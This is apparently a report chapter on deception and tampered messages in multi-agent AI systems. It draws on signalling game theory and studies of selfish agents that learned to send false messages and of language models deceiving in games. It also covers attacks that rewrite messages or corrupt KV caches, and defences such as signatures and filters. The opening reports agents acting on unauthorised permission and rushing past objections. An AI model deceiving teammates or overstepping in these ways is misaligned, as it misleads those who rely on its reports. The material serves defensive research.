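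Restricting who may write to an entry prevents many conflicts, but work can stop if the permitted writer disappears. One team on the board had made a single agent responsible for a shared file. When the file vanished, that agent didn't respond. A teammate with a backup weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing, then announced a countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed it. The responsible agent later returned and thanked the teammate. Treating silence as consent works only if the others have time to read the message, and in another case an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier proposal before going ahead.

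OpenAI is also building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task when they encounter persuasive peers. The models have to learn which senders have authority and over what, rather than ignore each other, because OpenAI also trains them to work in teams through an official tool. It believes the unofficial message boards grew out of that teamwork training. The new exercises could have stopped the agent that took GO as permission. They would help less with the mistaken belief about the scorer, which reached other agents as information rather than as an instruction.

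## Misleading signals when interests differ

The agents that spread the false claim about scoring on the ExploitGym board seem to have believed it themselves, and they had nothing to gain by misleading one another. But someone selling a car with a cracked engine gains if the buyer believes "it runs well", and the buyer loses, so the message's reliability depends on what the seller wants as well as what the seller knows. Game theorists have worked out how much information can get through in such a conflict, and researchers have since tested parts of the theory on trained agents and language models. In this work, the sender is an ordinary participant using its own channel, not an attacker who alters other agents' messages.

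### Deception with and without intent

In the traditional philosophical account, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. Some females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that respond, but the account excludes this case because fireflies presumably have no intentions about what other fireflies believe. It may also exclude a reinforcement learner, whose policy is only a rule for choosing messages.

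Functional accounts look at a signal's effects instead. In Skyrms's version, the best known, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and this benefits the sender and harms the receiver. This approach fits the evolutionary reading of Lewis's game, in which, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain, pairs of rules are judged by their effects, regardless of what an agent represents as preferable. It also suits experiments, because a researcher can count how often each message accompanies each state and compare the payoffs.

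The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis have argued that Skyrms's definition is seriously flawed, partly because it counts some true statements as misinformation. Suppose three states are equally likely, state 1 is the true one, and a message rules out state 3. The probability of state 1 rises from a third to a half, but so does the probability of state 2, which is false. Counting only messages that lower the probability of the true state would avoid this problem, but it would miss some half-truths. With four equally likely states, a message might raise the probability of the true state from 25% to 30% and that of a false state from 25% to 70%. A receiver that acts on the most likely state would then act on the false one.

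Intent still matters for deciding how to respond to a false message. One language model may repeat an error from its context, while another may write in its reasoning that it wants to mislead its partner. Correcting the context would stop only the first model from repeating the false message.

A lie works only if the receiver has reason to act on it. Suppose two states are equally likely and the sender always wants the receiver to choose act 1. The sender always sends A in state 1. In state 2, it sends A with probability x and otherwise truthfully sends B. After receiving A, the receiver should believe that the state is 1 with probability 1/(1 + x). If the receiver can get a guaranteed payoff of 0.7 by waiting, it should follow A only when this probability is at least 0.7, so the sender can lie in at most 3/7 (about 43%) of state 2 cases.

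But a sender that decides each case separately has no reason to stop at 43%, because sending A is always better for the sender as long as the receiver follows A. If the sender always sends A, the receiver's probability for state 1 stays at 50%, and the receiver waits.

### A biased adviser

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this problem in 1982. Their sender and receiver have partly different interests, and the messages cost nothing and bind no one. Suppose an adviser knows how much money a project needs, which is a number t between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A funder hears the adviser's message and chooses an amount a. The funder wants a to equal t, while the adviser wants it to equal t + b, where b is the adviser's bias. Their losses are

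funder: (a − t)²  adviser: (a − t − b)².

Suppose the adviser has a bias of 0.1. If the funder believed every figure, the adviser would add 0.1 to each one. The funder would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would then add 0.2, and so on. Exact figures therefore can't keep a stable meaning. Vague messages can keep one, because switching from one vague message to another may move the funder further than the adviser wants.

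Suppose the adviser says "low" when t is below a cutoff c and "high" when it is above. The funder's best response to each message is the average of the values it might stand for, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". An adviser exactly at the cutoff must find both messages equally good, so the amount it wants, c + 0.1, has to lie halfway between the funder's two responses:

c + 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 0.3.

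The funder therefore provides 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". At t = 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts. At 0.29 it wants 0.39 and prefers "low", while at 0.31 it wants 0.41 and prefers "high". Neither the adviser nor the funder can do better by changing only its own rule.

The adviser can convey at most two distinct meanings, however many phrases they use. For the adviser to be indifferent at a cutoff, the interval above it must be wider than the interval below it by 4b, which is 0.4 here. Three intervals would have widths of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1.2, but the whole range is only 1 wide.

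| What the funder learns | Funder's average loss | Adviser's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| **The exact value** | 0 | 0.010 |
| **"Low" or "high"** | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| **Nothing** | 0.083 | 0.093 |

On average, the adviser would also be better off if the funder always learned the exact value. The adviser can't achieve this by promising to be honest, because if the funder believed the promise, the adviser would gain by exaggerating.

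The model also shows that Skyrms's definition is hard to apply. When t is between 0.3 and 0.4, the adviser says "high", although the funder would lose less by responding as it does to "low" (0.04 instead of 0.09 at t = 0.35). The message also raises the probability of many false values, so it seems to meet the conditions for deception. Yet the funder knows exactly how the adviser uses "high" and loses less on average than it would without any advice. Whether the adviser benefits at the funder's expense depends on whether the comparison is with full honesty or with no advice.

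### The babbling equilibrium

The bottom row of the table describes the babbling equilibrium. The adviser's messages are unrelated to t, and the funder ignores them and always provides 0.5. As in the uninformative equilibria of Lewis's game, neither side gains by changing its rule while the other keeps its own. This is true for any bias.

When the bias is 0.25 or more, no equilibrium is informative, because even two intervals would have to differ in width by at least the whole range. The adviser can still talk at length, so how much two agents talk doesn't indicate how much information they exchange.

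### Costs that favour the truth

Free messages can fail in this way, so economists and biologists have looked for costs that make honesty worthwhile. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) describes two standard models. In one, the Spence game, employers can't see how qualified a candidate is, and any candidate can claim to be highly qualified. A signal can separate the candidates if it costs the less qualified ones more. If the job is worth 10, and a difficult course costs a qualified candidate 6 and an unqualified one 12, only the qualified candidate gains by taking it.

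In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a child can signal to a parent that it is hungry. Every child loses the same amount by signalling, but a hungry child gains more from being fed. Suppose food is worth 8 to a hungry child and 3 to one that is not hungry, and the parent feeds any child that signals. If signalling takes away 5, a hungry child gains 3 overall and the other child loses 2, so only the hungry child signals. If the loss were 2, both would signal, and if it were 9, neither would. Honest signalling is still wasteful, because the hungry child gives up 5 of the 8 it receives.

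A charge for sending a message therefore makes agents honest only if those for whom the message is true value the response more than those for whom it is false. A flat fee per message wouldn't make the adviser honest, because the adviser would pay the same to say "high" whatever the project needed. Requiring an agent to prove its competence by solving a hard problem is closer to the Spence game, because a competent agent can solve the problem with less effort.

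A penalty can apply to false claims alone, but someone has to detect them. If a lie gains the sender g, and a check exposes it with probability d, a fine of f removes the incentive to lie when

d × f > g.

If a lie gains the sender 3 and checks expose one lie in ten, the fine has to be more than 30 to deter lying. It will not deter a sender that can disappear before the check or has nothing to forfeit.

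Even suitable costs don't guarantee honest signalling. In Huttegger and colleagues' simple evolutionary model of the Spence game, a pooling equilibrium, in which candidates of both kinds send the same signal, exists for all parameter settings. Whether a population ends up there or at an honest equilibrium depends on how its members learn and which strategies they start with.

### Meanings that never settle

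Agents that are still learning may never reach an equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues study this with the replicator dynamic, in which strategies that do better than average become more common:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (payoff of strategy i − average payoff),

where xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i. Under this rule, communication can fail even when the players want the same thing. In Lewis's game with two unequally likely states, some starting points lead to receivers that always choose the act for the commoner state. Agents that fail to communicate therefore need not have conflicting interests.

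With completely opposed interests, the only equilibria are uninformative, but learning agents may not settle at one. Take two equally likely states, and let p be the probability that the sender uses A for state 1 and B for state 2, instead of the reverse. Let q be the probability that the receiver reads the messages that way. The receiver wins if its act fits the state, and the sender wins if it doesn't. The replicator dynamic then gives

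dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)
dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

Suppose p starts at 0.8 and q at 0.5. Message A is decent evidence of state 1, so the receiver learns to read it that way and q rises. This hurts the sender, which starts to use A for state 2 instead. Once p falls below 0.5, the receiver is mostly wrong and begins to reverse its reading. The sender then has reason to switch back. The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant, so the pair repeats the same cycle, with p moving between 0.8 and 0.2.

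At either extreme, the messages carry about 0.28 bits about the state, and they carry none only when p passes 0.5. Yet the receiver is right only half the time over a full loop, because the sender changes how it uses the messages whenever the receiver has learned to exploit the current pattern.

The philosopher Elliott Wagner analysed a richer case in 2012, whose payoffs resemble rock-paper-scissors. Under the replicator dynamic, the strategies changed chaotically and never converged, yet the messages continued to carry some information. An observer could work out what a message currently meant, but the meaning would later change, and small errors in measuring the agents' strategies would make it impossible to predict far ahead.

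These endless movements depend on an idealised learning rule. Huttegger and colleagues warn that small changes to the replicator dynamic can produce qualitatively different outcomes in signalling games. In the two-message example, if a small fraction of each population switches strategy at random, the loop gradually shrinks until p and q both reach 0.5 and the messages are meaningless. Real agents may therefore keep changing their code for a long time and still end up babbling.

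### Selfish negotiators

The experiments with trained agents began with messages that carried no penalty and had no agreed meaning. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) trained pairs of agents to divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent privately valued each kind of item from 0 to 10. The agents took turns, and either could end the negotiation by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they reached the turn limit without agreeing, both got nothing. The researchers varied this limit between 4 and 10 turns because, with a fixed limit, the agent that moved first could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

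In some versions, the agents could see each other's proposals, which were binding once accepted. In others, they could exchange non-binding strings of arbitrary symbols. Selfish agents learned only from their own reward, while "prosocial" agents learned from the sum of both rewards. The table shows the pair's total reward as a share of the highest possible total.

| Agents | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals | Neither |
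|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 75% | 87% | 77% |
| **Prosocial** | 99% | 92% | 95% |

Selfish agents did no better with symbols than without any channel. They mostly sent one symbol repeatedly, and in effect took random turns at claiming everything. Another network, trained to infer the agents' hidden values from their messages, was right 21% of the time for one selfish agent and 25% for the other, compared with 20% for a baseline without the messages. For prosocial pairs, the figures were 26% and 81%. One prosocial agent had learned to describe what it valued, and the other used this to choose the division.

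Cao and colleagues neither instructed their agents to lie nor directly rewarded them for it, and the selfish agents sent uninformative messages rather than false ones. Facebook's negotiating agents also learned from reward without instructions to lie, but they feigned interest in worthless items. They had started with English, so their partners could already interpret an expression of interest, whereas Cao and colleagues' agents had no such code to exploit.

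The result seemed to support the idea that communication requires cooperation, and Lazaridou and Baroni mention similar failures in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by letting others cooperate. But *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) found that agents with partly conflicting interests can use standard methods to learn to communicate. Its sender and receiver each have a target on a circle, and the two targets are 0° to 180° apart. The sender knows where the targets are, the receiver chooses a point after reading the sender's message, and each agent does better the closer that point is to its own target.

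Without information, the receiver's choice is on average 90° from either target. If the targets are 60° apart and the sender reveals everything, the receiver can hit its own target exactly, which leaves the sender with an error of 60°. Both do better than without communication. If the targets are 180° apart, the two errors always add up to 180°, so one agent can gain only what the other loses. In the experiments, the amount of communication was proportional to how closely the agents' interests aligned.

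The researchers also distinguished communication from manipulation. In this game, a message that reduces the sender's error to 60° but raises the receiver's to 110° has influenced the receiver, who would have done better to ignore it.

The same study returned to the game that Cao and colleagues had used. Communication emerged only if it benefited both agents, and competing agents learned to communicate after a slight change to the game. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the original failure, which depended partly on what the agents could gain from communicating in that game.

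### Repeated play and reputation

Cao and colleagues suspected that their agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier negotiations. An agent that said one thing and proposed another couldn't be punished in the next game. Suppose a lie gains 3 now but ends a relationship that would have been worth 1 in every later round. If there is always a probability w of another round, the sender can expect w/(1 − w) more rounds, so honesty pays when

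w/(1 − w) > 3, or w > 75%.

If the partner notices only half of all lies, w has to be above about 86%. Honesty is also fragile when both sides know which round is the last. A lie in the last round has no later consequences for the sender, so the partner has no reason to trust the message. The sender then has no future trust to lose by lying in the round before.

Reputation lets agents that weren't present for a lie punish the liar too. This deters lying only if agents can recognise one another and the liar loses more in future dealings than it gains from the lie. An agent escapes most of the punishment if it can reappear under a new name or if its partners can't tell others what happened.

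Being recognisable can instead expose a trusting agent to exploitation. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues had one agent negotiate with a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial, and sometimes gave each member a name tag. They then tested the agent against the prosocial members. When agents could exchange only proposals and the community had one prosocial member, a selfish agent that moved first earned 81% of its maximum reward without name tags and 96% with them. With five prosocial members, it earned 82% without name tags and 100% with them. The name tags helped the selfish agent learn whom it could exploit. They did not record who had been honest, and nobody could use them to punish the selfish agent.

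### A selfish agent in a cooperative team

An agent has much more opportunity to mislead others if they have already learned to rely on one another's messages. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a cooperative team of agents that moved around a grid and sent vectors of numbers to others within range. They then replaced one member with an agent that learned only from its own reward, while the rest of the team stopped learning.

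In two of the tasks, six agents earned rewards for entering unvisited cells. In the third, 16 agents had to reach separate destinations without occupying the same cell. The researchers also tested the selfish agent without its outgoing messages. Each pair of figures below gives the average reward of a cooperative agent, then the selfish agent's reward.

| Task | Original team | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent sends messages | After the team retrains |
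|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explore the whole grid** | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| **Explore one half** | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| **Reach a destination** | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

The ability to send messages raised the selfish agent's reward by 128%, 229% and 112%. To find out how, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to take a cooperative agent's message and reconstruct what that agent had observed. When they applied this network to the selfish agent's messages, it produced false maps of where that agent had been. The other agents' estimates of which cells the team had covered also became wrong.

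The selfish agent's messages can be judged false by the old code because its teammates were still reading them in that code, even if the agent was using a different one that the network couldn't read. Nobody had told the agent to lie, and its reward depended only on visiting cells or reaching its destination. Lying increased that reward by leaving the agent more cells or clearer routes. When the researchers divided the grid so that agents no longer competed for the same cells, the messages made no difference to performance.

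A follow-up, *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023), separated the effect of false messages from the effect of a selfish agent's presence. With one selfish agent and three cooperative ones, the team did about as well when the selfish agent passed on correct messages as when it sent none, so most of the damage came from the false messages.

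During training, the selfish agent had the advantage of learning from gradients computed through its teammates' networks, as the senders in DIAL did. An agent dealing with strangers normally can't do this.

When the team resumed training with the selfish agent present, it recovered most or all of what it had lost. The selfish agent then earned less than it had while silent, though its results varied widely between games. This fits Jaques and colleagues' argument that liars lose their influence, but the team had to train further to recover, and a deployed team may not be able to do that after each deception.

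Blumenkamp and Prorok did not train both sides at the same time, leaving that for future work. The recovery therefore shows only that the team could learn to resist one particular liar. A selfish agent that kept learning might find new lies, and the two sides could keep adapting to each other, as the sender and receiver do in the two-message game.

### Language models with something to gain

Language-model agents can lie from the first round because their partners already understand English. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), they negotiate in a game of conquest where their promises aren't binding. The paper notes that talk can help agents judge each other's reliability over time and so form alliances. But it also notes that language models inherit human biases and mental shortcuts, and that cheap talk has more influence on players that aren't fully rational. The funder in Crawford and Sobel's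 model knows exactly how much to discount the adviser's claims, but a language model may simply believe a confident promise, which would give a dishonest partner more room to deceive than the theory predicts.

Social-deduction games make lying part of the task. In *Among Us* (2025), Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had language models play a game in which hidden impostors kill other players and must then avoid being voted out in the discussion. The rules reward impostors for winning, which is hard to do honestly, but don't order them to lie. Models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. This would weaken repeated play and reputation as safeguards, since agents can't punish a lie they don't notice. The game is weaker evidence of how often a model would lie in a job that doesn't call for it.

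Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, gave language models a much narrower channel. Pairs of agents chose whether to cooperate in four simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's prompt described it as cooperative or selfish but didn't reveal its partner's description. Depending on the version, the agents exchanged English messages, sent ten numbers with no assigned meaning, or didn't communicate. The prompts told them to send messages, and asked them to "be convincing" when writing English, but never told them to lie. The payoffs depended only on the agents' choices in the game, so a lie could benefit its sender only by changing the partner's choice.

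The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, all weaker than the best models of 2026. Their decimal messages followed clear patterns. In Snowdrift, a game about who will clear a blocked road, both players earn 3 if they cooperate, and a player who leaves the work to the other earns 5. In 18 of 50 games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent wrote "3" ten times and the selfish agent replied with "5" ten times. The cooperative agent then cooperated, and the selfish agent left the work to it. If these numbers meant anything, the selfish agent was being honest about its plan.

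In Stag Hunt, where both agents do best by hunting together, the cooperative agent often wrote "4", the reward for joint success, and the selfish agent often wrote "3", the reward for hunting alone. This same exchange occurred 18 times, after which the cooperative agent cooperated nine times and refused nine times. Because "4" had no consistent link to the sender's choice, it was not a promise, and the nine refusals do not make the messages lies.

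To test whether the agents responded to the numbers, the researchers measured how closely an agent's choice depended on the number it had received most often. About one case in twenty would show a significant link by chance. In single-round games, they found a significant link in 21 of 60 cases. They found a link in 23 of 57 cases when the prompt asked for random numbers and didn't mention communication, and in none of 53 cases when a program supplied truly random numbers.

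These links don't quite establish that agents read each other's numbers. The second agent saw the first agent's message before replying. If that message affected both the reply and the first agent's later choice, the two would be linked even if the first agent had ignored the reply. Numbers from a program couldn't produce this pattern. Replacing only the partner's message, as in the causal tests from earlier research, would settle the question.

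The effect on cooperation differed by model. When two selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents played the prisoner's dilemma once, they cooperated 2% of the time after exchanging English messages and 53% after exchanging decimal numbers. For selfish GPT-4o agents, English raised cooperation from 0% to 14%. Less cooperation after a conversation doesn't imply deception, since an agent may have announced that it would not cooperate, as a selfish GPT-4o agent did in one published exchange.

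The researchers also had the agents play ten rounds in a row, but this was a weak test of whether reputation keeps language models honest. The agents knew how many rounds there would be and were told that only the final round would count towards their result. An agent caught misleading its partner in round three lost nothing unless the partner still held it against the agent in round ten, and a lie in round ten could not be punished later. In the final round of the prisoner's dilemma, pairs with one selfish GPT-4o agent cooperated 53% of the time if they had used English and 19% if they had seen only numbers. Pairs of selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated 18% of the time with English and 96% with only numbers. A better test would count every round towards the result and not tell the agents which round was the last.

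## Tampered messages and defences against them

A selfish agent misleads its team through its own messages. An attacker can also interfere with messages between honest agents, for example by changing a message before it arrives. The right defence depends on where the interference happens, so security researchers begin with a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows and can do.

### Threat models

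| Attack | What the attacker can change | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Altering a message in transit** | Messages on the links it controls, but not the agents themselves | At least the messages on those links, and sometimes the receiver's whole network |
| **Forging a sender** | It can add messages under another agent's name | The message format, and enough of the code to be believed |
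| **Taking over a team member** | Everything that agent sends, but no other agent's messages | What that agent observes, its secret keys and the team's code |

An outsider can forge a message so that it appears to come from a member of the team, or an attacker can take over a real member and send messages through it. Either attacker may also be able to plant a false entry in shared memory.

Researchers often assume a very well-informed attacker. The attacker in *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) has full knowledge of the agents' networks and can alter some of the messages that one agent receives. Assuming such an attacker is a good way to find a team's worst weaknesses, but few real attackers know so much.

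### Small changes to shared vectors

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, an early study by Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), shows how much this knowledge matters. Simulated self-driving vehicles helped each other detect objects. Each vehicle processed its laser scans with part of a neural network and sent the resulting numbers to the others. Each receiver combined these messages with its own data and drew a box around each object.

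One vehicle, the attacker, could change each number in its message by at most 0.1, which made the change hard to notice. Random changes of this size had no effect on detection, but changes calculated using the receiver's network severely impaired it in small teams. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean finding more of the objects present with fewer false detections.

| Vehicles, including the attacker | No attack | Attack | Attack on a receiver that uses medians |
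|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 86.3 |

More honest vehicles weaken the attack. If a receiver averages its inputs, a change of 0.1 in one of two inputs moves the average by 0.05, while the same change in one of six moves it by less than 0.02. More attackers strengthen the attack, and three attackers working together in a team of six lowered the score to 35.1.

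Taking medians made the receiver more robust because one extreme value has little influence on a median. But medians discard useful information, and they lowered the six-vehicle score from 92.9 to 90.8 when there was no attack. Training the network on attacked messages worked better when the researchers knew what kind of attack to expect. A team of four trained against one attacker scored 90.0 against one attacker but 75.3 against three.

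An attacker without access to the receiver's network can train a substitute and look for message changes that fool the substitute. In a test with two vehicles, this barely lowered the score, from 82.2 to 81.3. Networks trained for the same task can encode information differently, so a change that fools one may not affect another. When the attacker listened to real messages and trained its substitute to produce similar ones, the score fell to about 72. In a second task, with images of objects on a table, it fell from 66.3 to 42.6. Keeping the encoding private therefore offers some protection, but less once an attacker has heard enough messages.

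*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in attacks on vehicles, from lowering overall accuracy to hiding or inventing a single object. In the paper's simulation of a left turn, hiding one oncoming car caused a collision.

Language-model agents can also exchange internal numbers. A model's KV cache stores intermediate results for the text it has processed, and another copy of the model can use this cache directly. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) gave several "specialists" different parts of the evidence for a question. Each sent a coordinator a short text and its cache. With a small model, the coordinator answered 33.8% of 65 questions exactly right, compared with 23.1% when it received only text, although this difference could be due to chance.

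The researchers then replaced part of one specialist's cache with random numbers. The coordinator's accuracy fell from 32.3% to zero, while the specialist's text still looked normal. These changes were large, unlike those made to the vehicles' messages. Random numbers of a normal overall size did not cause such a drop.

### Rewritten messages between language models

Text gives an attacker less precise control than vectors, but anyone can read it. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (AAAI 2026), Yan, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to intercept messages between other language models, rewrite some of them and pass them on. The model controlled some of the links but could not alter the agents, and it could spread its changes over several rounds.

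The researchers tested three kinds of team. In a flat team, three agents discussed the task as equals and a separate model gave the answer. In a chain, three agents spoke in turn. In a hierarchy, messages passed only between a parent agent and its two children. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's goal appeared in the team's final output.

| Team | Coding | Research | Short programming problems | Physics | Biology | Maths |
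|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat** | 85.4% | 88.3% | 71.8% | 80.8% | 78.5% | 76.7% |
| **Chain** | 90.8% | 87.8% | 74.7% | 82.4% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| **Hierarchy** | 95.3% | 93.6% | 77.3% | 85.6% | 77.6% | 82.4% |

The attacker chose its own goal for each task, so it could pick an easy one. The success rates therefore don't measure how often it could have forced a goal chosen by someone else. Training greatly increased the attacker's success rate, which was only 32% to 36% without it.

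Another language model checked every message for signs of tampering, including whether it suited its sender and the task and whether anything in it seemed malicious. The attack scored between 67.5 and 82.6 for "stealthiness", where a higher score means harder to detect. Two older attacks that relied on openly persuading the receiver scored between 12.1 and 48.5.

Yan and colleagues define this score loosely and do not report how often the checker flagged honest messages. A score of 75 may mean that 75% of altered messages passed. If 75% of honest messages would also have passed, the checker could not tell the two apart. The checker and the agents ran on Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and a current model might detect more of the altered messages.

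### Signatures

The checker had to guess from the wording whether someone had altered a message. A digital signature settles this without any judgment about content:

1. The sender adds its name, the recipient's name and a serial number to the message. It then computes a digest, a short number that in practice changes whenever any part of the message does.
2. The sender uses a secret key to turn the digest into a signature, and sends it with the message.
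3. The receiver computes the digest of what arrived and checks it against the signature, using a public key that belongs to the sender.
4. The receiver rejects the message if the check fails, or if it has already seen the serial number.

The serial number stops an attacker from recording a genuine message and sending it again later. An attacker that controls only the links, like the one Yan and colleagues trained, has no secret keys, so it could not get a rewritten message past this check, but it could still block or delay messages.

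Brito and Baquero tested a similar check on caches, using one secret key shared by the sender and receiver. It accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. Such checks are designed to detect any alteration, so these figures mainly confirm that the program worked. A more informative result is that the coordinator still answered 33.8% of the questions correctly when it discarded one specialist's rejected cache and used the rest. In a second test with 100 questions, an attack lowered accuracy from 47% to 16%, and discarding the damaged cache brought it back to 45%.

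A signature proves where a message came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true. An attacker that has taken over a team member also has its key and can sign false messages. A signature also doesn't show that the sender and receiver use words in the same way. If the sexton has come to use one lantern for any small force, Revere will misread the signal even though the signature is authentic.

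Signature checks don't depend on what a message means, so an honest sender's messages still pass if they are unusual or its code changes. The checks cause problems when someone has a good reason to change a message in transit. *KVMARK* (2026), which proposes a hidden mark in the cache to reveal tampering, describes other work that compresses caches between agents and keeps only 10% to 20% of the positions. A signature on the full cache would not match the compressed one, so whoever compressed it would have to sign the new version, and the receiver would have to trust them too.

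Translating one model's cache into a form that another model can use raises the same problem. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) studies programs that do this. Even without an attacker, the translation changed which requests the receiving model refused. A signature on the original cache does not protect against such changes.

### Comparing messages with observations

A receiver can catch a lie from a genuine sender only by examining the content. The simplest filter compares a message with what the receiver can see for itself. In *SafeCoop* (2025), vehicles describe traffic to one another in ordinary language. The receiver converts each description to its own point of view and compares it with its own observations, allowing for objects that may be blocked from sight. It also looks for vehicles that disagree with the majority. An attacker posing as many vehicles might form the majority itself, so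 this check needs reliable signatures.

*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) points out that existing filters rely on the receiver's own perception, which is a mistake if an attacker has compromised that too. Even a receiver with perfect sensors can't directly check messages about things it can't see, which are the messages it needs most.

One defence is to judge a sender by the reports that the receiver can check. An attacker can exploit this by putting a lie in an otherwise accurate report. If a vehicle reports 20 cars and has invented one, 95% of its report is correct. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes a defence called ROBOSAC, which combines reports from random groups of teammates and compares the results with the receiver's own view. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ROBOSAC caught fewer than 5% of attackers that altered a single object, because one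 false object hardly changed the overall agreement.

Liu and colleagues instead keep a separate score for each vehicle's reports about each suspicious object. Their method, SABER, works as follows:

1. It looks for a vehicle that repeatedly reports an object nobody else has confirmed, or repeatedly fails to report one that should be visible to it.
2. It estimates from the other vehicles' reports whether the object exists, leaving out everything the suspect has said.
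3. It lowers the suspect's score for that object when its reports conflict with this estimate.
4. It limits its trust in the vehicle to the lowest of these scores, so true reports about other cars can't make up for the false one.

The researchers compared SABER with MATE, an earlier method that pools all of a vehicle's reports into one score. The tests used simulated traffic with three to five vehicles, one of which hid or invented an object for ten frames.

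| Method | Caught when hiding an object | Honest vehicles flagged | Caught when inventing an object | Honest vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MATE** | 97.2% | 14.5% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| **SABER** | 90.3% | 3.5% | 100% | 5.6% |

Before any attack began, MATE flagged more than 22% of vehicles, compared with at most 1.5% for SABER. Leaving out the suspect's own reports was essential. When the researchers put them back without changing the threshold, SABER caught none of the vehicles that invented objects, because the attacker's repeated reports counted as evidence for the objects it had invented.

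SABER still needs more than one honest vehicle that can see the place in question. With only one, there are two conflicting reports and no good way to choose between them. An attack that lasts one or two frames may also end before enough evidence builds up.

Filters are especially hard to use when agents have different information by design. Brito and Baquero note that an honest specialist may stand out because it saw something the others did not. Their text filter rejected 33 of 65 false statements (51%) and 89 of 188 honest ones (47%), so it did little better than rejecting statements at random.

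A filter that rejected caches containing unusually large numbers worked better. It caught every case of crude tampering without rejecting any unaltered caches. But when an attacker with full knowledge of the coordinator's model kept the numbers within the normal range, the filter caught none of 65 altered caches, and accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.7%.

Semantic drift makes false alarms more common. Suppose one message in 100 is false, and a filter catches 90% of the false messages while flagging 5% of the honest ones. About 15% of its alarms are then correct. If the senders' usage drifts and the filter starts to flag 30% of honest messages, only about 3% of its alarms are correct, and people will probably start to ignore them. Retraining the filter on recent messages fixes this, but it also lets a patient attacker gradually change what the filter classifies as normal.

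### Voting over subsets of messages

A filter that works against known attacks may fail against an attacker that adapts to it. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, raise this objection to earlier defences. One of them, from *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021), learns to spot an abnormal message and reconstruct what it should have been. Their own method doesn't try to identify the false messages. It limits how much influence they can have, whatever they contain:

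1. During training, the agent learns to act on its own observations and a small random selection of k messages. Nobody attacks it at this stage.
2. In use, the agent forms every possible subset of k messages from those it has received, and works out what it would do after reading each subset.
3. If it has to choose among separate actions, such as left or right, it takes the one with the most votes. If the action is a quantity, such as a speed, it takes the median.

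The attacker may change some of the messages in any way it likes, as long as these are fewer than half of the total. But a majority of honest messages doesn't guarantee a majority of clean subsets, because one false message is enough to taint a subset. With ten messages, two of them false, the numbers are:

| Messages in each subset | All subsets | Clean subsets | Tainted subsets | Share that is clean |
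|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 45 | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| 3 | 120 | 56 | 64 | 47% |

The eight honest messages form (8 × 7)/2 = 28 clean pairs. The guarantee for a quantity requires more than half of the subsets to be clean, so it holds for pairs but not for groups of three. Suppose the clean pairs give speeds between 40 and 50, and all 17 tainted pairs give 200. The median is the 23rd of the 45 values in ascending order, and the 28 lowest values all come from clean pairs, so the chosen speed is between 40 and 50.

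A value within the clean range can still be dangerous. Suppose 14 clean pairs suggest steering left around an obstacle, the other 14 suggest steering right, and the 17 tainted pairs suggest going straight. The median action is then to go straight into the obstacle. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the range may contain unsafe actions in extreme cases.

When actions are discrete, a majority of clean subsets isn't enough, because those subsets may vote for different actions. If the 28 clean pairs split their votes 10, 9 and 9 among three good actions, a bad action can win with the votes of the 17 tainted pairs. The guarantee therefore requires the winning action to have more votes than there are tainted subsets. Here that means at least 18 of the 45 pairs, so at least one clean pair must have voted for it. With groups of three, the winner would need at least 65 votes, more than the 56 clean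 groups could provide even if they all agreed. The agent can count the votes at every step to check whether the guarantee applies, provided it has not underestimated the number of false messages.

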